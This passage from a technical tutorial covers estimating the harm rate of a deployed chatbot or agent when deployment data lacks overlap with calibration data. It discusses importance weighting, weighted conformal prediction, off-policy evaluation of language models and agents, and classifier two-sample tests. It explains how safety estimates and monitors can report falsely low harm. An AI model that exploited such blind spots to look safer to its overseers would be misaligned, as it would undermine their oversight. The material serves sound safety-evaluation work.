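With the plain average, the operator can see that 30% of deployment is missing, because the weights average 0.7 instead of 1. Self-normalising divides by that average, which hides the gap and in effect assumes that sessions with tools are as safe as chats. Under full separation, every weight should be zero and self-normalising should fail outright, but a domain classifier rarely outputs exactly zero. If the classifier gives each chat some tiny probability of coming from deployment, the resulting weights cancel in the division and the operator gets an ordinary-looking harm rate calculated entirely from chats.

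### Which way the estimate errs

When overlap fails, the deployment harm rate has two parts:

R = (average of w(x) h(x) over calibration) + (uncovered share) × (harm rate in that share).

The plain weighted average estimates harm only from covered sessions and counts no harm from uncovered ones. Harm can't be negative, so on average the estimated rate is too low if any uncovered sessions are harmful. The error is largest when the new inputs are both common and dangerous. Clipping with exact weights also makes the estimate too low on average, unless the operator adds back the lost share. The self-normalised average can be too low or too high, depending on whether the uncovered sessions are more or less harmful than the covered ones.

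When the reward is non-negative, the same omission can only make the estimate too low. If the operator estimates how often the system completes a task, every uncovered session counts as a failure, so the true success rate can only be higher. The direction of the error depends on which outcome is scored as zero. If the operator scores a harmful session as −1 and any other as 0, uncovered sessions get the best possible score, and the estimate misses any harm in them.

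The operator can take advantage of this by estimating the share of harmless sessions instead of harmful ones. In the example with tools, the plain weighted average of "harmless" is 0.7 × 99.9% = 69.93%, so the harm rate could be as high as 30.07%. The same labels and weights gave a harm estimate of 0.07% when used directly. The two calculations would agree with full overlap and enough data.

A small sample has a similar effect even when overlap holds. The plain estimate is then correct on average, but only because rare, huge overestimates balance frequent underestimates. In the normal pair with 100 features, there is an even chance that none of 3,000 calibration examples lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the calibration centre towards the deployment centre, while about 93% of deployment inputs do. When no calibration example lies that far out, the weights average about 0.07 instead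 of 1. If harm is equally likely for every input, the estimate is then on average about 7% of the true rate.

Self-normalising would correct that error, but not one in which the harm depends on the input. Suppose the chatbot does harm on exactly those inputs whose weight exceeds 28,000, an example adapted from a construction in Chatterjee and Diaconis's proof. These inputs make up 67% of deployment, but a calibration sample of 3,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the plain, clipped and self-normalised averages will all be zero.

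## Weighted conformal prediction without overlap

An importance-weighted harm rate can be zero only because the calibration sample contains none of the inputs that cause harm in deployment. Weighted conformal prediction has some protection against this because it gives a weight to the new input as well as to the calibration examples. If the new input's weight is too large compared with theirs, the prediction set includes every possible answer. The guarantee is then true but vacuous, and the operator can see that the set rules nothing out. This protection depends on having the right weights, and an operator who has to estimate them can end up with small sets and a false coverage figure.

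### The algorithm

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction by changing how much each calibration score counts. The scores themselves stay the same. If the new input is x, calibration example i receives the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The new input also has a share, w(x) divided by the same total. Its true score is unknown and could be higher than all the others, so the algorithm assigns this share to a score of infinity. To find the threshold, the operator adds up the shares from the lowest score until they reach 1 − α. If the calibration shares add up to less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer.

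If every weight is 1, each share is 1/(n + 1) and the method reduces to split conformal prediction. Even then, coverage can fall below the target if the share at infinity is left out. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers ten calibration examples and a 90% target. Without the share at infinity, the threshold is the ninth score and coverage is 9/11, or 82%, whereas including it raises the threshold to the tenth score and coverage to 10/11, or 91%.

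In the earlier chatbot monitor example, nine labelled conversations and an 80% target gave a threshold of 0.60. Suppose that two of the nine are medical, with scores of 0.35 and 0.85, and that medical conversations then rise from 5% to 20% of traffic. Each medical conversation now has a weight of 4 and every other conversation a weight of 0.84, so the threshold depends on the new conversation's topic.

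| New conversation | Shares up to 0.60 | Shares up to 0.85 | Share at infinity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not medical | 67% | 94% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Medical | 55% | 78% | 22% | Infinite |

A new medical conversation gets 22% of the weight, more than the tolerated error of 20%. The nine old scores have the remaining 78%, which is less than the required 80%, so the prediction set contains all three labels.

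The proof resembles the one for ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose someone sees all ten conversations but doesn't know which is the new one. If the ten were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, a conversation's chance of being the new one is proportional to its density ratio, and its share equals that chance. The new score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

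This argument assumes independent examples, overlap and no conditional shift. The operator must also know the density ratios up to a constant factor, which cancels out of the shares. The ordinary method also has an upper limit on coverage, but Tibshirani and colleagues could not find a useful one for the weighted method without further conditions. One example can have a large share of the total weight, so coverage can be far above the target.

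They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, resampling the test data to shift two of the five features. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 82.2% coverage against a target of 90%. The true weights raised this to 90.8%, and weights from domain classifiers gave 91.0%. Even with only five features, one of the classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input came from deployment, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

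### When the set contains every answer

The set contains every answer when the new input's share exceeds α, which happens when

w(x) > α/(1 − α) × (total weight of the calibration examples).

With 300 calibration examples of weight 1 and a tolerated error of 10%, the limit on an input's weight is 300/9, or about 33. An input that is 34 times more likely in deployment than in calibration exceeds this limit, so its prediction set contains every possible answer. The limit falls to about 16 for a tolerated error of 5% and about 3 for 1%. At 1%, the prediction set for a medical conversation with a weight of 4 would also contain every possible answer.

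In the normal example with 100 features, suppose the weights of the 3,000 calibration examples average 1, which is their expected value. The limit is then 333 for a tolerated error of 10%, and about 91% of deployment inputs exceed it. Those inputs all get every label, so overall coverage is at least about 91%. The sets for the remaining 9% could all be wrong without violating the 90% guarantee. In most samples of this size, the weights average much less than 1, so the limit is even lower.

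If 30% of sessions use the new tools, the theorem doesn't apply, because overlap fails. The algorithm still gives a sensible result if the operator treats an infinite weight as a share of 1. Sessions with tools then get a prediction set with all three labels. Chats all have the same weight, so they get ordinary sets with 90% coverage. Overall coverage is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 100% = 93%, and the operator can see which sessions the old labels give no information about. If every session uses the tools, the method always returns all three labels.

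### Small sets with false coverage

That outcome requires an infinite weight for sessions with tools, but operators often cap their estimated weights. Suppose the operator caps every weight at 30 and rescales the calibration weights to average 1. With 300 calibration examples, a new input's share of the total weight is at most 30/330, or 9.1%. This is below the tolerated 10%, so the threshold is always one of the 300 calibration scores, however little the new input resembles the calibration data.

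The resulting sets can be small and wrong. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the monitor, trained on chats, assigns "harmless" a probability of 0.95 in every agent session. Every set then contains only "harmless". If 40% of the sessions are harmful, coverage is 60% instead of the claimed 90%.

A domain classifier has the same effect if its input leaves out the list of tools. Its weights may all be close to 1, and the agent's sessions will then get prediction sets calibrated for chats.

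Some methods leave out the share at infinity and divide the calibration weights by their own total, so they use the same threshold for every new input. Pournaderi proves that this omission has little effect on coverage in large samples if the chi-square divergence is finite. Without overlap the divergence is infinite, so this result does not apply, and the omission removes the part of the calculation that responds to an unusual new input.

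In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) restates a result by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès that bounds the average loss of coverage from wrong weights by half the weights' mean absolute error. When overlap holds, this bound equals the total variation (TV) distance between the deployment data and the reweighted calibration data. But reweighting cannot add new kinds of input to the calibration data, so under full separation the TV distance is 1 for any choice of weights, and a bound based on it allows any coverage from 0 to 100%.

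### Raising the target to allow for clipping

Clipping need not lead to false coverage if the operator also raises the coverage target. Wang and Goel designed their clipped estimator for cases where density ratios are unbounded or have to be learned. If a small region contains many deployment inputs but few or no calibration inputs, an estimator without a cap tends to exaggerate the ratio there. A few examples with huge weights can then move the threshold a long way, and coverage falls below the target.

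Their remedy raises the target of 1 − α by the estimated share of deployment lost to clipping, plus a small allowance for estimation error. They prove that coverage is then at least 1 − α on average if the true ratio is in the family of functions the estimator chooses from. In the medical example, a cap of 2 loses 10% of deployment, so a 90% target becomes 100% and every set contains every label. A cap of 4 loses nothing, so the target needs no increase for clipping. In the normal example with 100 features, even a cap of 100 loses 91%, so every set again contains every label.

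The operator also has to estimate the lost share, using the average of the fitted weights. If the family contains only constant functions, the fitted weight is about 1 for every input, whatever the shift, so the estimated lost share is about zero and the target barely changes. Wang and Goel's theorem subtracts a penalty from the guaranteed coverage when the family doesn't contain the true ratio, but the operator can't estimate that penalty.

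One test of the method used wildlife photographs from different camera locations in calibration and deployment, with a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction's coverage was well below the target on average. The clipped method's coverage stayed near 80% and varied less between trials than that of the alternatives, but with caps of 40 and 80 it was also significantly too low.

### Errors that the data cannot reveal

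Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, separate the causes of failure in one bound, which they call a deployment certificate. If the target miss rate is α, the true miss rate in deployment is, with high probability, at most

α + (weight error × score dependence) + conditional shift + sampling error.

| Term | Meaning | Can the operator measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight error | Mean absolute difference between estimated and true weights, over calibration inputs | No, though a very low effective sample size is a warning |
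| Score dependence | Half the largest difference in miss rate between inputs, at any threshold | Partly, from calibration labels |
| Conditional shift | How much the miss rate for a given input changes | Only with deployment labels |
| Sampling error | Error from having a limited number of calibration examples | Yes, from a formula |

If the weight error is 0.3 and miss rates differ by up to 20 percentage points between inputs, the product of the first two terms is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percentage points. The product is zero if the weights are exact or if the scores are equally reliable on all inputs. Without overlap, an operator who relies on the second condition has to assume that the scores are equally reliable on kinds of input that staff have never labelled.

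Lou and Luo used images of clothing to show that errors in the weights can go undetected. They shifted the deployment images towards those on which an image classifier was least certain, and aimed for a miss rate of at most 10% in at least 95% of trials. When the domain classifier received the image classifier's probabilities and several summaries of its uncertainty, the miss rate exceeded 10% in 6.5% of trials. When it received only the probabilities, the miss rate exceeded 10% in 28% of trials. The estimated weights were too even, so the effective sample size stayed near 80% of the actual sample size and did not reveal the error.

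More calibration data makes a method that ignores the shift fail more often. In one of Lou and Luo's simulations, such a method exceeded its limit in 28% of trials with ten calibration examples and in all trials with 250, because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the wrong error rate. Their own method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of the trials with ten examples, and stayed within the limit in the rest. With 250 examples, it always found a threshold and exceeded the limit in 7.9% of trials.

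They also tested it on satellite images from countries absent from the calibration data, where it exceeded the limit in 1.6% of trials. But they included only data that had passed a check for overlap, so this result is little evidence of how it performs without overlap.

### Keeping only the supported inputs

Another option is to drop the deployment inputs that have no support in the calibration data and claim coverage only for the rest. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) does this with a form of kernel mean matching. The basic method chooses capped weights for the calibration data, without estimating densities, so that the weighted averages of a large family of functions match their averages on the deployment data. The selective version also chooses which deployment inputs to keep.

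They tested it on molecules, using the 15% of each dataset farthest from its centre as deployment data. The table gives the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, for targets from 50% to 90%.

| Benchmark | No weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| HIV (blocking the virus's replication) | 18.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
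| BBB-Martins (passage from blood to brain) | 42.4 | 31.9 | 21.3 |

The selective version kept half of the deployment molecules, and its coverage claim applies only to those. On BBB-Martins, coverage for the kept molecules was still far from the target.

The operator chooses in advance what fraction of the deployment inputs to keep. Under full separation, the method would still keep half of them, although none would have any support. It also leaves out the share at infinity, so it would give these inputs an ordinary finite threshold. The operator therefore needs separate evidence that at least the chosen fraction has support.

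### Coverage for one calibration sample

The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues averages over calibration samples, but an operator has only one. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage*, Pournaderi calculates how far to raise the target so that coverage is at least 1 − α for, say, 95% of calibration samples. For large samples, the margin is roughly proportional to √(V/n), where

V = α² × (mean squared weight) + (1 − 2α) × α × (average ratio in the top α of deployment).

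The last factor is the density ratio averaged over the fraction α of deployment inputs where it is highest. Earlier bounds depended on the largest ratio for any input, which can be much too pessimistic. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the calibration data to about 1% of the deployment data. The largest ratio is 21, but few inputs have it, so for α = 5% the new V is a quarter of the worst-case value.

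For the medical shift, with known ratios and α = 10%, Pournaderi's formula gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points for 3,000 calibration examples, so the operator would set the target at 92.7% instead of 90%. With 300 examples the margin is 9.2 points. With 250 it exceeds 10, which would put the target above 100%, so the procedure would return every answer.

A better choice of threshold can't remove this cost entirely. Pournaderi proves that for any rule that sets one threshold for all inputs, there is a problem on which coverage misses the target by at least

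0.18 × √(mean squared weight × α(1 − α)/n)

with probability at least one quarter, once n is large enough. To keep this error constant, the sample has to grow in proportion to the mean squared weight.

Estimating the ratios adds a further error of unknown size. The calibration data and fitted weights are compatible with both the true deployment distribution and the one implied by the weights. Pournaderi points out that no procedure using only these data and weights can determine which of the two distributions its guarantee applies to.

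Pournaderi's other paper covers shifts with an infinite mean squared weight. It proves that the error in the weighted score distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if and only if the chi-square divergence is finite. The divergence is infinite, for example, when calibration and deployment inputs are normal with the same mean but deployment inputs have three times the variance. In that case, and under a condition on the scores of extreme inputs, Pournaderi's result for heavy-tailed ratios implies that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/∛n. Halving the error takes about eight times as many examples, instead of four.

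### A bound without density ratios

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that requires neither density ratios nor overlap. The operator chooses weights between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, and the new input always has a weight of 1. Giving recent examples more weight, for instance, suits gradual change. On Australian electricity-use records, ordinary prediction intervals fell far below 90% coverage for a long period, while the weighted method stayed close to 90%.

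For independent examples, with all the calibration examples from one distribution, their result implies that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (total calibration share) × (2TV − TV²).

Here TV compares whole examples, including their labels, so the bound also allows for conditional shift. In the medical example TV is 0.15, so with 300 equally weighted examples and a 90% target, the bound guarantees at least 62% coverage. Wang and Goel mention a simpler argument that gives 75% by subtracting TV from the target once.

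When TV reaches 1, the last factor is also 1. The calibration share and the share at infinity add up to 1, so the bound becomes

coverage ≥ (share at infinity) − α.

With 300 equal weights and α = 10%, the lower bound on coverage is −9.7%, which gives no information. The operator can raise the share of weight at infinity by reducing the calibration weights, but the bound becomes positive only when that share exceeds α, and the prediction set then contains every answer. Barber and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which all the calibration weights are zero and no coverage is lost, but the prediction interval is the whole number line.

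They also prove a sharper version that compares only the scores, which can help when calibration and deployment differ in ways that don't affect the scores, as with the date stamp. But each score depends on the true label, so an operator needs deployment labels, or an assumption about them, to know how far the scores have shifted. The agent has no labelled sessions, so the distance between the score distributions could be anything from 0 to 1.

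## Off-policy evaluation when the new policy acts differently

A system's inputs can shift because users change, because the operator adds tools, or because the system makes different choices. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose its actions. Off-policy evaluation uses logs of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. This helps with safety because the operator can estimate whether the new policy would do harm without running it. An operator who has both policies can also often calculate the density ratios needed for importance weighting instead of estimating them.

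Each log records a trajectory, which is a sequence of states (what the system sees), the actions it took in them and the outcomes. The probability of a trajectory depends on the policy's choices and on how the environment responds. If the environment responds to both policies in the same way, its part cancels when one probability is divided by the other. As Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, the importance weight of a whole trajectory is then a product of per-step ratios:

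w = new(a₁|s₁)/old(a₁|s₁) × … × new(a_H|s_H)/old(a_H|s_H).

Here new(a|s) and old(a|s) are the probabilities that the new and old policies take action a in state s, and H is the number of steps, called the horizon. Overlap requires the old policy to have some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

### Twenty coin tosses

Suppose the old policy tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps in a session, and the new policy is deterministic. Overlap holds, and no per-step ratio exceeds 2. But a session's log matches the new policy only if all 20 tosses picked the actions the new policy would take, which has a probability of one in 2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. Matching logs have a weight of 1,048,576, and all others have a weight of zero.

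The chance that 10,000 logs contain a match is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the estimated harm rate is zero, even if the new policy does harm in every session. If the logs contain one match and that session was harmful, the estimate is about 105, although a harm rate can't exceed 1.

The operator would need about 3.1 million logs for a 95% chance of at least one match. To claim a harm rate of at most 0.1% by the rule of three, it would need 3,000 harmless matches, which would require about 3.1 billion logs.

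### What the main estimators save

An action can't affect outcomes that came before it. Per-step weighting uses this fact by multiplying each outcome only by the ratios up to that step. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, write the estimate as the average over logs of

ρ₁r₁ + ρ₂r₂ + … + ρ_H r_H,

where r_t is the outcome at step t and ρ_t is the product of the first t ratios. Of the 10,000 logs, about 5,000 match the new policy at the first step and about 10 match it through the tenth. On average, fewer than one matches through the fourteenth. The operator can therefore estimate harm in the first few steps, but harm at the end of a session is as hard to estimate as before. Per-step weighting does not even reduce the variance in every case, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse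 of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*.

A doubly robust estimator adds an outcome model, which someone has trained to predict the outcome from the state and the action. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(average prediction for the new policy) + (average over logs of w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)).

The second term uses the logs to correct the model's errors. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the weights or the model are right, which is why it is called doubly robust. A good model leaves only small errors to reweight, which reduces the variance. In the coin-toss example, however, every weight is zero unless the logs contain a match, so the correction is usually zero and the estimate is just the model's prediction. More generally, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that the doubly robust estimate is almost as wrong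 as the model if the average weight in the sample is close to zero and the model's errors all have the same sign.

Marginalised state weights keep much more of the data usable. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes weighting each step by how often the new policy visits that state and takes that action, relative to the logging policy. Suppose the coin-toss problem has only one state and the harm at each step depends only on the action taken there. About 100,000 of the 200,000 logged steps then show an action that the new policy would take, and each has a weight of 2. Jiang and Xie use a problem with one state and two actions to show that trajectory weighting can fail on an easy task.

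| Estimator | Largest weight in the example | Overlap it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 1,048,576 | Every sequence of actions the new policy can produce |
| Per-step | 2 at step 1, 1,048,576 at step 20 | Every such sequence, up to the last outcome that counts |
| Doubly robust | Same as the weights it uses | Same, unless the outcome model is right |
| Marginalised state weights | 2 | Every pair of state and action the new policy reaches |

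State weights have two drawbacks. The operator has to estimate them, because how often each state is visited depends on how the environment responds, which is usually unknown. The state must also include everything in the past that affects what happens next. In the bank-transfer experiment, a second payment of $1,000 broke the rules only because the agent had already sent the first, so the state would have to record earlier payments. A language model's output can depend on anything in its context, so the safest choice of state is the whole text so far. But then only one path leads to each state, so the state weight equals the product of ratios used in per-step weighting.

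The problem can also be smaller when the two policies share routines. Guo and colleagues consider policies that choose between routines several steps long. If both policies carry out each routine in the same way and every routine takes five steps, a policy makes only four choices in 20 steps. One log in 16 then matches the new policy, or about 625 of the 10,000.

### Lower bounds and their premises

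Jiang and Xie show that if no per-step ratio exceeds C, the error of trajectory weighting is, with high probability, at most proportional to √(Cᴴ/n) for n logs of H steps each. For C = 1.05, Cᴴ is only 2.7 after 20 steps, but about 17,000 after 200. To keep Cᴴ constant as the horizon grows, C − 1 has to shrink in proportion to 1/H, so the new policy has to stay very close to the old one. They add that self-normalised and doubly robust versions depend on the horizon in much the same way.

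Guo and colleagues show that the error can be that large, which an upper bound alone doesn't prove. They prove that the mean squared error of per-step weighting can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ, and that the self-normalised version can need a number of trajectories proportional to 2ᴴ to reduce its error by a constant. These are worst cases for particular estimators, so another method may do better on the same problem, as state weights do in the coin-toss example.

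According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), no estimator can avoid exponential dependence on the horizon in general when the number of states is large, unless it makes further assumptions. A variation on the coin tosses shows why. Suppose each sequence of 20 actions leads to its own final state, and harm depends only on that state. Two worlds could then differ only in whether the final state the new policy reaches is harmful. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 logs from the old policy contain no visit to that state. In that case the logs look the same in both worlds, so any estimator must give the same answer for both, even though the new policy's harm rate is 0% in one and 100% in the other.

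Methods that learn a value function (the expected future outcome from each state and action) can avoid the exponential growth. They need overlap only for states and actions, but they also need a family of functions that suits the problem. Jiang and Xie point out that in reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary prediction, it is often not enough for the family to contain the correct function.

### Actions the old policy never took

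The coin-toss example has overlap, so enough logs would solve the problem. Overlap fails when the new policy takes an action that the old one never took. Researchers call this deficient support, and it is common because real systems follow fixed rules. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the examples of clinical guidelines that exclude a treatment for some patients and advertising systems that never show certain ads outside set criteria. Operators can prevent deficient support by making the old policy occasionally try every action at random, but that may be unacceptable for dangerous actions.

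If the new policy takes an action that the old policy never took, importance weighting counts no harm from that action, just as it counts none from any input the data doesn't cover. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) states that the size of the error equals the expected outcome from such unsupported actions.

An outcome model can predict the result of a new action, but only by extrapolating from actions in the logs. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call the assumption behind this extrapolation strong and unverifiable. For example, one model might predict the results of using a payment tool from those of web searches, and another from those of sending emails. Both could fit the logs equally well, and testing them on held-out logs wouldn't show which predicts payments better, because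 those logs contain no payments either.

Double robustness does not help, because the correction term needs logged outcomes. For an unsupported action there are none, so the model's prediction goes uncorrected. If the weights are exact, the doubly robust estimate is on average

(true harm from supported actions) + (predicted harm from unsupported actions).

Suppose the new policy uses a payment tool in 30% of sessions and the old one never did. The true harm rate is 0.1% in sessions without payments and 20% in sessions with them. The outcome model predicts 0.5% for every session.

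| | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.07% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.5% |
| Doubly robust | 0.22% |
| Truth | 6.07% |

The correction makes the estimate worse here because it removes only one of two errors that partly offset each other. The logs could correct the model's overly pessimistic predictions for sessions without payments, but not its error about payments.

Tamano proposes a way around some gaps in support. The method calculates weights from an earlier context, such as a patient's condition last month, instead of the current one. A rule may exclude a treatment for patients in a certain condition today, but other patients who shared their condition last month may have received it since. The method assumes that the outcome model's error does not depend on the current context once the earlier context and the action are known. It doesn't work for a tool that the old policy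 never used in any context, because the probability of using that tool is zero for every earlier context too.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) compares restricting the actions, extrapolating the outcomes and restricting the choice of policies, and favours the last. Khan and colleagues instead separate the part of the new policy's value that the data determine from the part the data don't determine, and report a range for the value.

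### Releasing a new language model on an old model's logs

Suppose the operator wants to replace the chatbot's model and has labelled responses only from the old one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the weight of a response is a product over all its tokens. The variance of this product grows exponentially with the response's length, as Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *VESPO*.

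Even very similar models can differ too much for off-policy evaluation. Suppose the new model gives the tokens it writes about 1% more probability, on average, than the old model does. The log ratio then averages about 0.01 per token, so the KL divergence for a 2,000-token response is about 20. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold of exp(KL), an accurate estimate starts to become possible at roughly 485 million labelled responses.

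The logs can also lack support for the new model's responses, because many systems never choose tokens below some probability. If the old system would have excluded 0.2% of the new model's tokens, about 98% of the new model's 2,000-token responses contain at least one such token and so could not have appeared in the logs.

Researchers who train language models face the same product of ratios, because the responses they train on often come from a slightly older version of the model. Shen and colleagues describe two common remedies. One weights each token by its own ratio, and the other replaces the product with the geometric mean of the ratios. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that both are biased as corrections for the shift. This bias may be tolerable in training, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety estimate. In the example above, the geometric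 mean turns a typical weight of 485 million into 1.01, so the estimated harm rate for the new model would be almost exactly the old model's.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to evaluate new models from an old model's logs. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and used Llama 3.3 70B's responses as the logs. They used GPT-5's quality scores as the reference. The effective sample size was below 1% of the logs, equivalent to 20–35 responses, for a larger model, a changed system prompt and a deliberately unhelpful configuration. It should have been 100% for an exact copy of the old model but was 26%, which suggests that the calculated token probabilities were themselves unreliable.

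Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Landesberg and Narayan averaged 94% by generating new responses with each configuration and scoring them with a cheap judge model calibrated on reference scores. A doubly robust estimator did no better, because there was so little overlap that it relied almost entirely on its outcome model.

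Generating new responses removes the need for weights, but the judge was still calibrated on the old model's responses. For the unhelpful configuration, the calibrated judge's scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan could detect this error only because they had reference scores for that configuration's own responses.

Instead of using token probabilities, Xiang and colleagues convert each prompt and response into a vector that represents its meaning. They choose weights that bring the labelled responses as close as possible to the new model's. The basic version gives each new response's weight to the nearest labelled response. They then use the weighted labels to correct the scores of a group of small judge models. In one test, they used labels for other models' responses to estimate how often people preferred GPT-4's responses to those of rival models.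 The average error was 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on how they combined the judges, compared with 9 to 13 for a doubly robust estimator.

Errors of that size may be acceptable for comparing models, but they are far too large for a harm limit of 0.1%. The method still assumes that there is overlap between the vectors and that the judges' errors change smoothly from one vector to the next. Every new response has a nearest neighbour, however distant, so the method gives an ordinary-looking answer even without overlap. So far it covers only single responses, not conversations or agents.

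### Agents

For agents, the ratios multiply over the tokens of every action in a session. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), Liu, Xiong and colleagues measured them on four benchmarks, which included online shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulation. They weakened each new agent by replacing some of its actions with random ones. With half the actions replaced, the logarithm of the trajectory weight reached a magnitude between 18 and 35, depending on the benchmark. A magnitude of 35 corresponds to a factor of more than a quadrillion.

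They then checked whether each estimator ranked the versions in the same order as their real scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the order matches exactly, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Estimator | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Trajectory weighting | −0.61 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Direct outcome model | −0.07 |
| Learned value function | 0.10 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 |
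| Simulated environment | 0.82 |

The figure for self-normalised weighting makes the method look better than it is, because some of its high correlations came from ties between weights too small for the computer to represent. The best method, which Liu and colleagues developed, trains a model on the old logs to simulate the environment, then runs the new agent in the simulation. Most comparisons involved only five versions of an agent, so the uncertainty is large. For one of the household agents, the 95% interval for the simulator's correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.

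A correct ranking also doesn't establish a harm rate, and Liu and colleagues give no bound on the simulator's error. They did not test agents whose behaviour was entirely outside the logs. If the operator's agent calls a payment tool that never appears in the logs, the simulator generates a made-up reply from the tool, and the estimated harm rate depends on that reply.

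## Classifier two-sample tests

Importance weighting, weighted conformal prediction and off-policy evaluation all need overlap, but each can give a normal-looking answer without it. A classifier two-sample test is a direct check for missing overlap. The operator trains a domain classifier, as in density-ratio estimation, then checks whether it does better than chance on held-out inputs. The operator can start testing as soon as some live traffic has arrived.

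### The procedure

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the test in five steps in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. Suppose the operator has the 3,000 test conversations and collects 3,000 live ones.

1. Label each test conversation 0 and each live conversation 1.
2. Shuffle all 6,000 and split them into two halves.
3. Train a classifier on one half to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
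5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high. This probability is the p-value.

If the two distributions are the same, each guess on the held-out half has a 50% chance of being correct. The number of correct guesses then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 27, so the chance of an accuracy above about 51.5% is less than 5%. A permutation test replaces the binomial calculation with a simulation. The operator shuffles the held-out labels many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the classifier is at least as accurate as it was on the real labels.

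Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 3,000 held-out conversations, a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% has a 71% chance of passing the 5% threshold, and one with 51% has a 29% chance. Training on more of the data tends to produce a better classifier but leaves fewer examples to test it on.

If each conversation has more features than there are training examples, a linear classifier can separate even two random halves of the same dataset, so high accuracy on the training half is not evidence of a shift.

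*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports this difficulty with models that screen prompts for harmful content. For three of four such models, a logistic regression on their internal representations separated the original prompts from the shifted ones perfectly, and every importance weight fell to the minimum allowed. On the one type of shift Leong remeasured, reducing the representations to 32 dimensions raised weighted conformal prediction's coverage by 33 percentage points for one model and 20.5 for another. The original and shifted prompts did differ, but with enough dimensions the regression could have separated them perfectly even if they had not.

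Holding out examples also fails if the held-out examples are not independent of the training half. If each tester wrote ten conversations, a random split puts some of them in each half, and the classifier can score well by recognising the testers' habits. The operator should keep each tester's conversations in the same half.

### From accuracy to total variation

The held-out accuracy also measures how far apart the distributions are. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, give a short proof. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to calibration. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is

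½ P(A) + ½ Q(not A) = ½ [1 + P(A) − Q(A)].

The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. Any other classifier does no better, which gives

TV ≥ 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1.

An accuracy of 95% therefore means that TV is at least 0.90, up to sampling error. With 3,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution, lowers this bound to 0.855 at 95% confidence. The Wilson interval, a closer approximation that Lu and colleagues use in practice, gives 0.886.

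The accuracy has to be balanced. With 3,000 test conversations and only 150 live ones, a classifier that always predicts "test" is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, which gives no information about TV.

Lu and colleagues applied the test to road-test recordings from self-driving cars running the same software version. Their classifier distinguished different weeks in one region with 53.3% accuracy, so TV was at least about 0.07, and different regions in one week with 66.5% accuracy, so TV was at least about 0.33. These figures are more informative than p-values. In their simulations, a small shift (53.1% accuracy) and a large one (64.9%) both had a p-value of 0.012, the smallest possible with the number of shuffles they used.

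High accuracy also implies large density ratios. If no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in calibration, TV is at most 1 − 1/B. A TV of 0.90 therefore means that the density ratio is at least 10 for some inputs.

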